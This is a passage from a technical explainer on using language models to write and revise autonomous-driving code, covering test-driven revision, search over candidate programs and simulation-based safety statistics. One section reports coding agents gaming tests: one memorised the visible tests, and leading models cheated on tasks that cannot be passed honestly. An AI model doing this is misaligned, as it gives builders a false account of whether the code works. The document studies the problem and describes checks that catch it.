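*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by defining a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns failure into success. Its system tries three replacements per step, whereas a driving replay can try all five actions. The system found working repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). On programming problems, asking the model to revise its own answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow, but the edits were larger. ADRD's coder, which rewrites the whole function each time, may face the same trade-off.

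Programming was also the only one of their four task types on which they reran the changed attempt. On the others, they used a predicted outcome instead. A driving simulator can readily rerun everything, so this test is easier to apply to driving code than to most agent tasks. It still won't find every cause. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, reruns raised the share of correctly identified steps only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

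Companies replay real drives in a similar way. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulates the few seconds after a safety driver takes over to estimate what its system would have done. It calls the results "informative, but not definitive". Nobody knows for certain how the other people on the road would have reacted.

### From a patch to a rule

The replay shows that the function should have slowed at 40 metres, so the smallest repair is to raise the threshold to 41. This works for the reported crash and fails from 45 metres:

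| Rule for slowing | Starting gap | Gap at each second |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25 m | 40 m | 40, 20, 5, contact |
| Below 41 m | 40 m | 40, 25, 15, 10, 10 |
| Below 41 m | 45 m | 45, 25, 10, contact |

Many starting gaps besides 45 metres also lead to a crash. The gap shrinks by 20 metres for each second the car holds its speed, so a car that starts above the threshold has between 21 and 40 metres left when it first drops below it. Slowing from 40 to 20 metres a second takes 30 metres, and the car crashes if it has 30 or less. With whole-metre starting gaps, it crashes from 41 to 50, 61 to 70, 81 to 90 and so on, or half of all starting gaps above the threshold.

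A better rule starts from the cost of waiting. Let the closing speed be 5k metres a second, so that the ego vehicle needs k `SLOWER` commands to match the car ahead. If it holds speed for one more second, it gains 5k metres. It then slows every second and gains 5(k − 1), 5(k − 2) and so on, down to zero. The total is

5k + 5(k − 1) + … + 5 = 5k(k + 1)/2

The car may therefore hold its speed only if the gap exceeds 5k(k + 1)/2 metres. At a closing speed of 20 metres a second, k is 4 and the limit is 50 metres. At 15, 10 and 5 metres a second, the limits are 30, 15 and 5. In code:

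```python
k = max(0, math.ceil(closing_speed / 5))
if k > 0 and gap <= 5 * k * (k + 1) / 2:
    return "SLOWER"
return "IDLE"
```

Starting from 45 metres, the gaps are now 45, 30, 20, 10, 5 and 5 metres. A fixed threshold of 51 metres would also prevent the crash, but the car would then slow down behind another car that is 50 metres ahead and pulling away.

The rule only prevents contact, and only under its assumptions. From a starting gap of 51 metres, it leaves the ego vehicle 1 metre behind the other car at 72 kilometres an hour. A usable version would add a following distance to the limit, and subtract a car's length from the gap if the observation gives distances between the vehicles' centres. The assumptions also need checking against the simulator. In highway-env, speed falls gradually after each command, which adds about 3 metres per step to the distance needed, so the limit at a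 closing speed of 20 is about 62 metres rather than 50. The derivation also doesn't allow for the car ahead braking.

"Raise the threshold to 41" would repair only one run, so the summariser should instead give a rule that addresses the cause: "Hold speed only if you could wait a second and still slow down in time." This rule belongs in the tactic, together with the formula. Running the full test set can show whether it makes other scenarios worse, and a formal proof can cover every starting gap at once.

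### How much the feedback should contain

ADRD's main measure is the average time driven safely. A score of 2.5 seconds could come from a car that slowed too late and hit the vehicle in front, or from one that slowed for no reason and was hit from behind. The first needs a longer slowing distance and the second a shorter one, so the score alone isn't enough to choose the right revision.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) calls this "feedback aliasing" and tests its effect in two grid games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python program that controlled all ten players, then revised it three times. In some runs, the model received its previous code and the average reward. In others, it also received measures of efficiency, equality between players, how long resources lasted, and how many players stayed active.

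In the game Cleanup, players must clean a river so that apples grow, and having too few cleaners can produce the same low reward as having too many. The extra measures raised efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 for Gemini and from 1.14 to 1.37 for Claude. In Gathering, where the reward already indicates the right correction, they made almost no difference (4.58 against 4.59, and 3.47 against 3.53). This pattern supports the explanation, though each setting had three runs and the ranges for Gemini in Cleanup overlapped considerably. It also suggests that a collision report should include at least which part of the car was hit, the closing speed and any needless braking.

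Another option is to give the model examples of its failures. In *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Tang and Kejriwal, 2025), six models wrote programs that collect energy on a grid. After each round, the model received its three lowest-scoring cases, and the process stopped when the average score no longer rose. When the energy was scattered randomly and the grid had obstacles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score improved from −0.48 to 3.27 and Claude 3.7's from 1.32 to 2.82. Most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds.

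DeepSeek-R1's programs got worse in every setting, by 4% to 20%, perhaps partly because the published procedure returns the latest program even if that program scored lower than the previous one. The results for o3-mini, the model in ADRD, are harder to use because its first drafts have the same scores as o1's revised programs in all ten settings, which looks like a copying error. On a separate task that required unlocking a door and fetching a box, revision raised the success rate of o3-mini's program from 0% to 84%.

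Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues acknowledge that their feedback doesn't identify which part of the code caused a problem. A collision report that included the branch and the compared values would identify it. Neither experiment tests this kind of detail, so the argument for including it relies on attribution studies, such as Chen and colleagues', and on how little work it takes to record. The test files should stay hidden from the coder.

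### Editing the code first and the instructions second

A builder can try the two repairs in a fixed order instead of asking a model where the fault lies. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi, 2026) does this for programs that steer a small robot around obstacles to a goal. One model writes the program, and automatic tests check it. If the program fails, a second model edits the code once. If the tests still fail, the second model adds rules to the first model's prompt, and the first model writes a new program.

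In one published run with GPT-5.2, the first program brought the robot within 102.5 pixels of the goal. After the code edit, the robot got no closer than 199.9 pixels. The second model then added rules to the prompt, including one to start an escape manoeuvre after 25 steps without progress. The new program passed every test after one more code edit.

Each model had five runs of up to 20 rounds on the two-dimensional task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a passing program at the first attempt in three runs, GPT-5.2 in two and GPT-4o in none. Every Sonnet and GPT-5.2 run had succeeded by round 5, and every GPT-4o run by round 15. Tripathi and colleagues didn't compare alternating between code and prompt edits with making only one kind of edit, so the value of alternating is unclear. The task also had no moving obstacles.

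Still, the order would suit the car-following crash. The first failure would lead to a quick edit, perhaps from 25 to 41. A second failure, from 45 metres, would send the problem back to the tactic, where the formula belongs. But that only happens if a test starts from 45 metres or another gap at which the edited code still crashes.

### What feedback repaired in collision-avoidance code

Nouri and colleagues, at Volvo Cars and Swedish universities, ran the most relevant experiment, because it involved driving code and an industrial simulator. GPT-4 had to write a function that changes lane when braking can't prevent a collision. In three of the seven test scenarios, run at 120, 80 and 40 kilometres an hour, a car cuts in 0.4 seconds ahead of the ego vehicle and brakes. Two more add a vehicle that blocks the left lane. The last two contain no threat, and the ego vehicle must stay in its lane.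 The ego vehicle kept a constant speed, so only steering could prevent a collision.

GPT-4 wrote 20 first drafts and revised each one once. For each revision, it received the previous code, descriptions of the scenarios, and the passed and failed tests in ordinary language. Six of the 20 revisions failed to run in some or all scenarios. Of the other 14, five passed more tests than their first drafts. The best passed all seven tests, up from four.

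The 14 revisions raised the share of tests passed by an average of 9.2 percentage points, and the five that improved raised it by an average of 37 points. With seven tests per program, those averages imply that the five gained 13 passes in total and the other nine lost four. The feedback clearly led to some repairs, but most revisions did not help.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the feedback rather than from a second attempt. In the lane-change task, one first draft and one revision passed everything. In an easier task, adaptive cruise control, 6 of 20 first drafts and 5 of 14 revisions passed everything. At the first drafts' success rate, 14 new programs would have produced about four successes, roughly one fewer than the revisions did. None of the five smaller open models in the study produced a fully successful program through revision, possibly because the code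 and the report together were too long for them.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would very likely break fewer programs. It still makes sense to handle the uncertainty as Nouri and colleagues did. They alternated between revising old programs and starting new ones, and kept whichever version passed the most tests, which was practical because a draft, its revision and all the simulations together took under three minutes.

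## Choosing test scenarios and deciding which version to keep

The revision loop becomes a search when a builder generates many versions and keeps the best, as Nouri and colleagues did. The language model proposes programs, the simulator scores them, and the builder keeps the high scorers for further revision, so behaviour that raises the score tends to survive even if nobody wanted it.

This is usually called evolutionary search because versions compete and the better ones are used to produce new versions. *EvoSignal* (2026), which applies the method to traffic-light programs, traces it to systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which an automatic evaluator scores programs and a language model improves the promising ones.

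### What the score rewards

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write Python functions to land a simulated spacecraft by firing its engines. The search kept ten functions at a time, scored each by its average reward over ten flights, and asked the model to improve on the better ones. After about 200 calls to the model, the best function was 59 lines long and landed successfully on 70% of flights. A neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, landed successfully on 60% after a similar amount of simulated flying.

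The network's average reward was clearly better, though, at 214 against the written function's 144. The written function tended to land cleanly or fail completely, and average reward, unlike success rate, reflects how bad each failure was. Likewise, two builders could keep different driving programs from the same search if one ranks them by the share of runs without a crash and the other by average reward.

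The ten-point lead in landings is also small. If both percentages come from ten flights, as the search's own score did, they differ by a single landing. Results vary widely between runs of the search. Five runs of a shorter version, with about 45 calls each, had an average reward of 67 and a standard deviation of 56, so a builder who runs the search once may get a far worse program than the same setup can produce.

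### A population of driving programs

LangProp (Ishida et al., 2024) applied evolutionary search to driving, using GPT-3.5 to write the programs. It keeps up to 20 programs at once. In each update, every program chooses a speed level and a turning angle for each situation in a batch of recorded traffic situations. LangProp averages each program's scores to get its priority. GPT-3.5 then receives the two programs with the highest priority, each with the situations on which it did worst, and writes two new versions of each. LangProp scores the four new programs on the same batch and ranks them with the rest.

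A bad revision does little harm in this scheme because the original stays in the population and ranks above it. One full run took around 700 updates and 2,800 GPT-3.5 responses, and cost roughly $150.

The priority after batch k is

P_k = (S_k + W_{k−1} P_{k−1}) / (N_k + W_{k−1}), with W_k = γ(N_k + W_{k−1})

N_k is the number of situations in the batch, S_k the sum of the program's scores on them, and W the weight earlier batches still carry. P and W start at zero. The factor γ sets how much earlier batches count. Suppose a program averages 0.9 on its first 100 situations and 0.5 on the next 100. Its priority is 0.7, the plain running average, if γ = 1, and 0.5 if γ = 0, because the first batch then no longer counts.

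A running average smooths out luck, which helps when batches are small. But in driving, the programs' trips keep adding new situations to the store, so an old score may be based on a set of situations that has since changed. Ishida and colleagues therefore used γ = 0 for driving and drew a fresh batch of at least 1,000 situations each time. This was practical because the programs run fast.

The scores come from comparing each program with an expert, in this case a driving program that the researchers wrote by hand. A program earns 1 point when its speed level matches the expert's. It loses 10 points for a runtime error or for a turning angle more than 10 degrees from the expert's. In the versions with crash penalties, it also loses 10 points for repeating a speed choice that led to a crash or other violation within two seconds, if the expert would have chosen differently.

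Such situations become rare as the programs improve, so LangProp gives them 100 times the usual chance of entering a batch. If a store of 10,000 situations includes ten that led to a crash, a uniform random draw of 1,000 would contain about one of the ten. A program that repeated the choice that led to the crash would score −10 instead of +1 on that situation, which would lower its average by 0.011. With the extra weight, the draw would contain practically all ten, and repeating those choices would lower the average by 0.11, enough to push the program down the ranking.

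Ishida and colleagues then ran the top-ranked programs in CARLA. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for every violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Longest6 is a set of 36 longer routes with denser traffic.

| Situations used to score the programs | Training routes | Test routes | Longest6 |
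|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of the expert only | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Expert recordings and the programs' own driving | 36.2 | 41.3 | 22.6 |
| The same, with crash penalties | 64.2 | 61.2 | 43.7 |
| The programs' own driving only, with crash penalties | 70.3 | 80.9 | 55.0 |
| For comparison: the hand-written expert | 88.9 | 95.2 | 72.7 |

The first four rows used the same language model. Only the situations and the penalties changed, and the score on training routes rose from 0.07 to 70.3. On both the training and test routes, the best version also beat two driving programs that other research groups had written by hand, TransFuser's and InterFuser's.

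The driving score gives 50 points both to a car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian and to a car that stops halfway without hitting anything. Anyone using the score to select driving code should therefore record the number of collisions separately.

### The program that stood still

The programs in the first row of the table never got their cars moving in the simulator. They survived selection because, when a car is stationary, the expert almost always keeps it stationary too. Suppose the expert waits 20 seconds at a red light and the recording keeps two situations per second. The expert keeps the car stationary in 40 situations and sets it in motion in the next, so a program that never leaves a standstill gets 40 of the 41 right.

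On the training routes, these cars completed an average of 0.37% of the distance. Their violation factor was 0.97, the best of any driver in the comparison, including the expert at 0.95. If Ishida and colleagues had selected programs by violation factor alone, they would have chosen this one.

Letting the programs do their own driving removed the fault. When a program's car sits still for no reason, the store fills with situations in which the expert would have moved, which lowers the program's priority. Scores on the expert's recordings predicted driving performance poorly. The best version had a lower training score than some of the others, perhaps because its batches contained more crash situations.

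ADRD scores programs by how long they drive safely, so it can have the same fault if a builder adds speed levels down to zero. A car that stops in the middle of a motorway might well survive the whole run, since the simulated cars behind will brake for it. Once programs can stop the car, the score should therefore also include distance covered or a penalty for needless stops.

### Harder scenarios and forgotten ones

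A fixed set of scenarios stops exposing faults once the code handles all of them. In COvolve, Sygkounas and colleagues have GPT-5.2 write both the scenarios and the driving programs. In each round, GPT-5.2 first writes several variants of the current program, each with one structural change, and the system keeps the variant that does best in the newest scenario. GPT-5.2 then writes several variants of the traffic, and the system keeps the one in which the existing programs do worst.

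Increasing the difficulty gradually seems to matter. When the researchers asked for a program for the hardest scenario without first working through the intermediate ones, the program consistently failed, even after repeated revisions.

A scenario writer with this goal would soon produce crashes that no program could avoid, so the prompt requires at least one safe way through the traffic. It also forbids buses and trucks because they could block the road, which means the programs are never tested around large vehicles in these scenarios.

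Because each new program only had to do well in the newest scenario, the newer ones did worse in earlier scenarios. Engineers call such a failure a regression, meaning that a revision has broken something the code used to handle. To keep track of this, COvolve runs every program in every scenario, 100 times each, and enters the success rates in a table called a payoff matrix. Here is a small one with made-up numbers:

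| | Light traffic | Cars that brake abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| Older program | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Newer program | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Neither program is good in both scenarios. COvolve's answer is to keep both and pick one at random before each trip. If it picks the older program with probability p, the success rates are

light traffic: 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p

abrupt braking: 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

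Both are 0.6 at p = 0.4. Any other p makes one of them lower, so 0.4 gives the best worst case. With more programs and scenarios, COvolve solves the same problem by linear programming. It chooses the probabilities p_i that maximise the lowest expected success rate across scenarios, min_j Σ_i p_i m_ij, where m_ij is the success rate of program i in scenario j. In game theory, this is the equilibrium of a game between someone who picks programs and an opponent who picks scenarios.

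In the example, the mixture raises the worst case from 0.4 to 0.6, but the average over the two scenarios is 0.6 for the older program, the newer one and the mixture. On any given trip, the car still runs one program with a known weakness. Random choice helps against an opponent who studies the programs and attacks their weak points, which ordinary traffic doesn't do. A program that recognised the kind of traffic and used the right rules for it would reach 0.9 and 0.8. The matrix is therefore probably more useful to a builder than the mixture, because it shows where a newer program scores low on a scenario that an older one handled well, and the builder can send those regressions back to the coder.

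In the unfamiliar second town, the mixture succeeded on 71% of trips and the newest program alone on 62%. Picking among all programs with equal probability gave only 13%, so most of the earlier programs must have failed there nearly every time. These figures are averages over two repetitions of the whole process, with 100 trips each. The standard deviations were 9 points for the newest program and 5 for the mixture, so the newest program's better repetition about matched or beat the mixture's worse one. Two repetitions are too few to tell whether the mixture is really better.

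Sygkounas and colleagues didn't include a simpler remedy in their comparison, which is to select each new program on all the scenarios so far instead of only the newest. This might have made the forgetting much milder without needing a mixture.

### Failure routes, regression routes and held-out routes

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses test routes more carefully, in a system that is only partly generated code. A neural network does the basic driving, and the researchers never retrain it. Conventional programs called "skills" handle tasks such as merging, passing an obstacle and obeying signals, and rules determine when a skill takes over the steering or the speed. A small vision-language model suggests which skill to use, and a safety filter checks every command. Coding agents based on GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 helped to analyse records of the car's trips and revise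 the skills and rules.

One revision concerned a vehicle that partly blocked the lane just before a junction. The skill for crossing the junction could reserve the controls first, which blocked the skill for passing the obstacle from using them. Under the new rule, the crossing skill waits if there is room to finish passing before the junction. The rule uses measured distances and nothing specific to the route where the problem appeared, so it is more likely to work on other routes than a patch like raising a threshold from 25 to 41 metres.

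The development routes, which the coding agents could learn from, were of two kinds. Some were routes on which the neural network or the current system failed. The rest were regression routes, which the researchers reran to check that a revision had not spoiled good performance. All other routes were held out, meaning that nobody used them to revise the system or check for regressions. Here are the driving scores on three sets of CARLA routes, with and without ROSE-Drive, for a neural network called AutoMoT:

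| Benchmark | Routes | AutoMoT alone | With ROSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive v0.0.3, development | 82 | 76.3 | 97.4 |
| Bench2Drive v0.0.3, held out | 138 | 97.6 | 97.9 |
| Bench2Drive v0.0.4, development | 60 | 76.8 | 95.6 |
| Bench2Drive v0.0.4, held out | 160 | 87.2 | 98.4 |
| Fail2Drive, development | 68 | 65.6 | 79.0 |
| Fail2Drive, held out | 132 | 79.5 | 91.8 |

The main result on the first benchmark is a gain of 8.0 points across all 220 routes, but about 98% of that gain comes from the 82 development routes. On the 138 held-out routes, the car succeeded on 129 both before and after the code was revised.

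AutoMoT already did so well on the held-out routes that it had little left to gain, because the researchers had put difficult routes into the development set. A builder can avoid this by dividing the routes at random before looking at any failures. The revisions did help on held-out routes in the other two benchmarks, which had more room for improvement. Successes on those routes rose from 117 to 152 of 160 and from 91 to 125 of 132.

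Huang and colleagues also tested the system on each new benchmark before revising it for that benchmark. On Bench2Drive v0.0.4, which has new routes but the same 44 types of traffic situation, the system raised AutoMoT's score from 84.3 to 95.1 before these revisions. The revisions then raised it only to 97.7. On Fail2Drive, which adds unusual objects, layouts and behaviour, the gain before revision was 6.5 points, about half of the final 12.6. The skills carried over very well to new examples of familiar situations, and less well to unfamiliar ones.

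The strongest evidence comes from Longest6, which the researchers used only to test finished stages. AutoMoT's score rose from 25 to 36, 44 and then 52 over three stages. With SimLingo, a different neural network that played no part in developing the stages, the score rose from 22 to 36, 39 and 47. The first increase includes the gain from adding the skills, extra perception and safety filter. The later increases, which total 16 points for AutoMoT and 11 for SimLingo, come from the revisions themselves, since the neural networks stayed the same. A score of 52 is still not good driving, because AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive completed 91% of the average route but penalties took away roughly two fifths of its points.

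To find out which parts mattered, Huang and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time:

| Configuration | Successful routes out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 60 |
| A skill hands back control without first checking that the network can take over | 55 |
| Simple decision trees select the skills, instead of the vision-language model | 50 |
| Extra perception and safety filter, but no skills | 41 |
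| A skill always takes over steering and speed together | 41 |
| AutoMoT alone | 39 |
| A rule-based planner replaces AutoMoT | 27 |

These routes come from the benchmark used to develop the first stage, and the researchers included 18 of them because AutoMoT drove them badly. The gap between 39 and 60 therefore overstates the benefit on ordinary routes. Each configuration had only one run, so a difference of five routes could easily shrink on a repeat, though a difference of 20 probably wouldn't disappear.

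The last row shows that the rule-based planner, with the same perception and skills, did worse than AutoMoT on its own. A better planner might have closed the gap, but in this system the written rules worked best when they corrected a neural driver in particular situations.

### Code that passes the tests and misses the point

Every score described so far is a proxy for what the builder wants, and coding agents often score well without achieving it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination and added no new requirements, so a program that meets the description should pass both.

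Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. Driving functions are short, so their gaps should be among the smaller ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

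Deliberate cheating was rare. Most failures came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together, such as a database that passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The equivalent in driving is a function that correctly brakes for a slowing car and gives way to a car coming up in the left lane, but does something dangerous when both happen at once. A test set with one hazard per scenario would not reveal this.

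Ranking versions by the visible tests alone can select one that cheats. In the clearest case, a search had already produced a genuine program that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead kept a later version that had memorised the answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. Longer searches didn't reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the largest gaps often grew. Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on another task.

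*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tests models on tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating. The leading models of the time frequently cheated, and the stronger ones generally did so more often. This can be reconciled with Zhao and colleagues' finding that stronger models have smaller gaps if, as seems likely, a capable model solves the task properly when it can but is also better at finding a way around the test when it can't.

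An unavoidable crash in the driving test set, such as the one with four slow cars side by side, is this kind of impossible task. It pressures the coder to find a way to pass that isn't a driving rule, which is another reason to screen out scenarios with such crashes before choosing which version to keep.

Two checks catch the crudest forms of memorising. First, the builder can slightly shift every vehicle's starting position and speed and rerun the scenarios. A sound rule should pass nearly as often as before, while a program tied to the exact starting values will fail. Second, the builder can search the code for conditions that match a particular test and that the tactics don't justify. Neither check reveals a program that handles combinations poorly, so the builder still needs scenarios the coder has never had feedback on.

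### A procedure for keeping or rejecting a version

Put together, these results suggest a routine with three sets of scenarios and a few rules fixed in advance.

Before the first revision, the builder divides the scenarios at random and sets one part aside for the final test. Similar scenarios should stay together in the division, because a scenario with a starting gap of 45 metres is practically the same test as one with 46. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of 300,000 generated driving scenarios, varies seven things, including road layout, driver behaviour, traffic density and difficulty. A builder with a collection like this could reserve all the scenarios with certain road layouts or kinds of driver, much as Sygkounas and colleagues reserved a town.

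**The loop needs a regression set that keeps every scenario added to it.** The set starts with scenarios the code should handle, including some easy ones and some that combine two hazards. Every crash that leads to a repair is then added, along with close variants. For the car-following crash at 40 metres, the variants cover a range of other starting gaps and closing speeds. Each entry needs a stored starting state so that two versions of the code face exactly the same traffic.

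**Compare versions scenario by scenario.** Totals can hide regressions. Suppose the current version passes 188 of 200 scenarios and the coder offers two revisions:

| | Passed | Newly passed | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision A | 193 | 9 | 4 |
| Revision B | 190 | 2 | 0 |

Revision A has the higher total, but it crashes in four scenarios that the current version handles. The builder should keep B for now and return A to the coder with the four new collision reports. A higher total does not justify a regression, but there may be good reasons to accept one, for example if the car now takes longer to overtake but no longer cuts in too close to other cars. In that case a person should look at the scenario and decide.

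**The builder should choose among the surviving versions using fresh scenarios.** The coder eventually gets feedback on everything in the regression set, so scores there drift upwards. A new batch of scenarios for each round gives a fairer comparison. *PlannerForge* (2026) lists several sources, including systems that turn traffic rules into scenarios, extract scenarios from recordings of real traffic, or search for the manoeuvres by another car that cause the most trouble. This last method finds weaknesses fastest, but its failure rate is a poor guide to performance in normal traffic, so the builder should report those scenarios separately. After the comparison, the batch joins the regression set.

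**The stopping rule should be set before the loop starts.** *SignalClaw* (2026), another system that evolves traffic-light programs, sets a maximum number of generations and a threshold for stagnation, and carries the best program so far into each new generation. A driving project might allow 40 revisions and stop early after eight in a row without an accepted version. Writing the limits down matters more than their exact values, because otherwise it is tempting to stop at the first lucky score. The output should be the last accepted version, even if the coder has written newer ones.

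The builder freezes the code, runs it once on the final set of scenarios, which were withheld from the start, and reports the result, including any crashes. If the result is bad, the builder can still revise the code. But once anyone uses those crashes to change the code, the scenarios become part of the regression set, and the next final test needs new ones.

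## What a good simulation record shows about safety

After the final test, somebody has to decide what the result is worth. The results that Zeng and colleagues published for ADRD are a good case to judge, because the record is short enough to check by hand. They ran the generated code in highway-env at three traffic densities, along with DiLu's language model and a neural network that learned by PPO, the reinforcement-learning method, over 90,000 decisions, or 25 hours of simulated driving. The driving times are averages over 20 random scenarios:

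| | ADRD | DiLu | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving, 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 25.15 s | 23.00 s | 10.90 s |
| Safe driving, 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 16.75 s | 16.00 s | 8.60 s |
| Safe driving, 6 lanes, density 3.0 | 13.55 s | 10.10 s | 5.50 s |
| Time per decision | under 0.000001 s | 12.4 to 14.3 s | 0.0002 s |

The car needs an action every second, and DiLu takes longer than that to choose one, so it can drive only in a simulator that waits for it. ADRD is faster than PPO, but the difference has no practical value because PPO is already 5,000 times faster than the car requires. These decision times also cover only the function itself. In a real car, the sensors and brakes would take far longer than either program.

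### What the averages leave out

The driving times are harder to interpret because Zeng and colleagues don't report the time limit for a run, any measure of spread, or how many runs ended without a crash. An average of 25.15 seconds could come from a program that usually finishes or from one that nearly always crashes late.

A reader can work out some of this from the averages. The function acts once a second, so each run presumably lasted a whole number of seconds, and 20 runs averaging 25.15 seconds total 503 seconds. If every run had reached the time limit, the average would be a whole number, so at least one run ended early. At least one run must have lasted 26 seconds or more, because the average is above 25, so the limit was at least 26 seconds.

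The runs in denser traffic add up to 335 seconds at the middle density and 271 at the highest. If the same time limit applied there, at most 12 and 10 of the runs could have been full-length, so the program with the best times in the comparison failed in at least 8 of 20 scenarios at the middle density and at least 10 of 20 at the highest. If the limit was 30 seconds, the length of the drives in DiLu's original tests, the program also failed in at least 4 of 20 scenarios at the lowest density. If it was highway-env's usual 40 seconds, the program failed in at least 8 of those 20.

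Some of these crashes were probably unavoidable whatever the code did, because ADRD's restricted actions never let the car drop below 72 kilometres an hour. Zeng and colleagues also seem to have known that the traffic was too dense for collision-free driving. For a separate experiment on the structure of the programs, they chose densities between 0.75 and 1.25 to keep the programs largely free of collisions.

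The comparison with DiLu is hard to judge without the spread. Suppose the limit was 30 seconds, 16 runs reached it, and the other four lasted about 6 seconds each. The standard deviation would then be about 10 seconds, which gives a standard error of 10/√20, or 2.2 seconds, for an average over 20 runs and roughly 3 seconds for the difference between two such averages. ADRD's leads over DiLu at the three densities are 2.15, 0.75 and 3.45 seconds. The lead at the middle density amounts to 15 seconds over all 20 runs, and one lucky run could account for that. Because ADRD leads at every density, its code is probably at least as good as DiLu, but the record doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

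The lead over PPO, 14 seconds at the lowest density, is too large to be luck. Still, 25 hours is a short training run for reinforcement learning, and a longer one might have narrowed the gap.

The runs also cover little distance. At 20 to 40 metres a second, a car travels 0.5 to 1 kilometre in a 25-second run, so all 20 runs at the lowest density total 10 to 20 kilometres, about the length of one commute.

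### What 20 clean runs would establish

Suppose that a later version passes all 20 scenarios. If it crashes with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)^20. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

So a program that crashes in almost 14% of runs would still produce a perfect record one time in 20. The same method gives bounds for other results:

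| Crashes | Runs | 95% upper bound on the crash rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 20 | 22% |
| 4 | 20 | 40% |
| 0 | 299 | 1% |
| 0 | 2,995 | 0.1% |

For clean records, a quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs.

Even a 1% crash rate is poor when a run lasts only 25 seconds. A half-hour motorway trip contains 72 stretches of that length, so a car with a 1% risk of crashing in each would crash on about half of its trips.

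The bound also depends on how the builder chose the runs. They have to be independent, because 20 near-copies of one scenario provide little more evidence than a single run. They also have to come from the traffic that the claim is about. Twenty clean runs on a dry, straight, four-lane road provide no evidence about safety on a slip road.

### Picking the best of 20 versions

A revision loop produces many versions, and this weakens a perfect record considerably. A version that crashes in 10% of runs passes 20 independent runs with probability 0.9^20, or 0.12. Suppose the loop produces 20 such versions, all equally bad, and each faces 20 fresh runs. The chance that at least one of them passes is

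1 − (1 − 0.12)^20 ≈ 0.92

On average, two or three of the 20 will have a perfect record. The builder will keep one of these and may well find a convincing reason in its code to think it better than the rest.

This is easy to fix in simulation. Running the chosen version through 20 new scenarios would expose it 88% of the time. Alternatively, the builder can lengthen the original test from 20 runs per version to 57, which lowers the chance that any of the 20 bad versions passes to below 5%.

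Reusing the same 20 scenarios for every version further weakens the record as evidence, because versions that descend from one program tend to share its faults. Suppose 20 versions all crash when a car pulls in close from the right, which happens in 10% of random scenarios. There is a 12% chance that none of the builder's 20 scenarios includes this, and then all 20 versions get perfect records from the same lucky draw of scenarios.

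If the scenarios do include the dangerous manoeuvre, the coder receives a collision report and patches the code, perhaps only for that one starting position. The coder keeps revising until the score is perfect. The formula (1 − p)^20 no longer applies, because it assumes that the code doesn't depend on the scenarios. It is valid only for held-out scenarios. Zeng and colleagues call their 20 scenarios random, but they don't say whether the agents had already used them to revise the code.

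### How far the car would have to drive

Crashes per run are hard to compare with human driving, which safety agencies measure by distance. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety agency, 1.10 people died for every 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. (The rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.99, but the first quarter usually has a lower rate than the year as a whole.)

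The standard calculation of the distance needed to match such a rate comes from RAND, an American research institute. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, treated each mile as a trial with a tiny chance of a death. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of miles without a death must be at least

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

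With C = 0.95 and the 2025 rate, R is 1 − 0.000000011, and n is 272 million miles, or 438 million kilometres. Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million miles from the 2013 rate of 1.09. By their estimate, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars had a death rate 20% lower than human drivers, they would need to cover 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

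*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection is correct in general, but it doesn't affect RAND's 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula. It also matters little for the 5 billion miles RAND says are needed to show a 20% improvement without the 80% condition, because about 43 deaths would occur over that distance, enough for the normal approximation to work.

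ADRD would need between 440 and 870 million runs of 25 seconds to cover 438 million kilometres without a death. Highway-env doesn't compute injuries, so the builder would have to treat every crash as potentially fatal or, more easily, compare crash rates instead of death rates. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, a car needs to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it matches the rate of crashes that American drivers report to the authorities. ADRD failed at least once in its first 20 kilometres, though in far denser traffic than most drivers ever meet.

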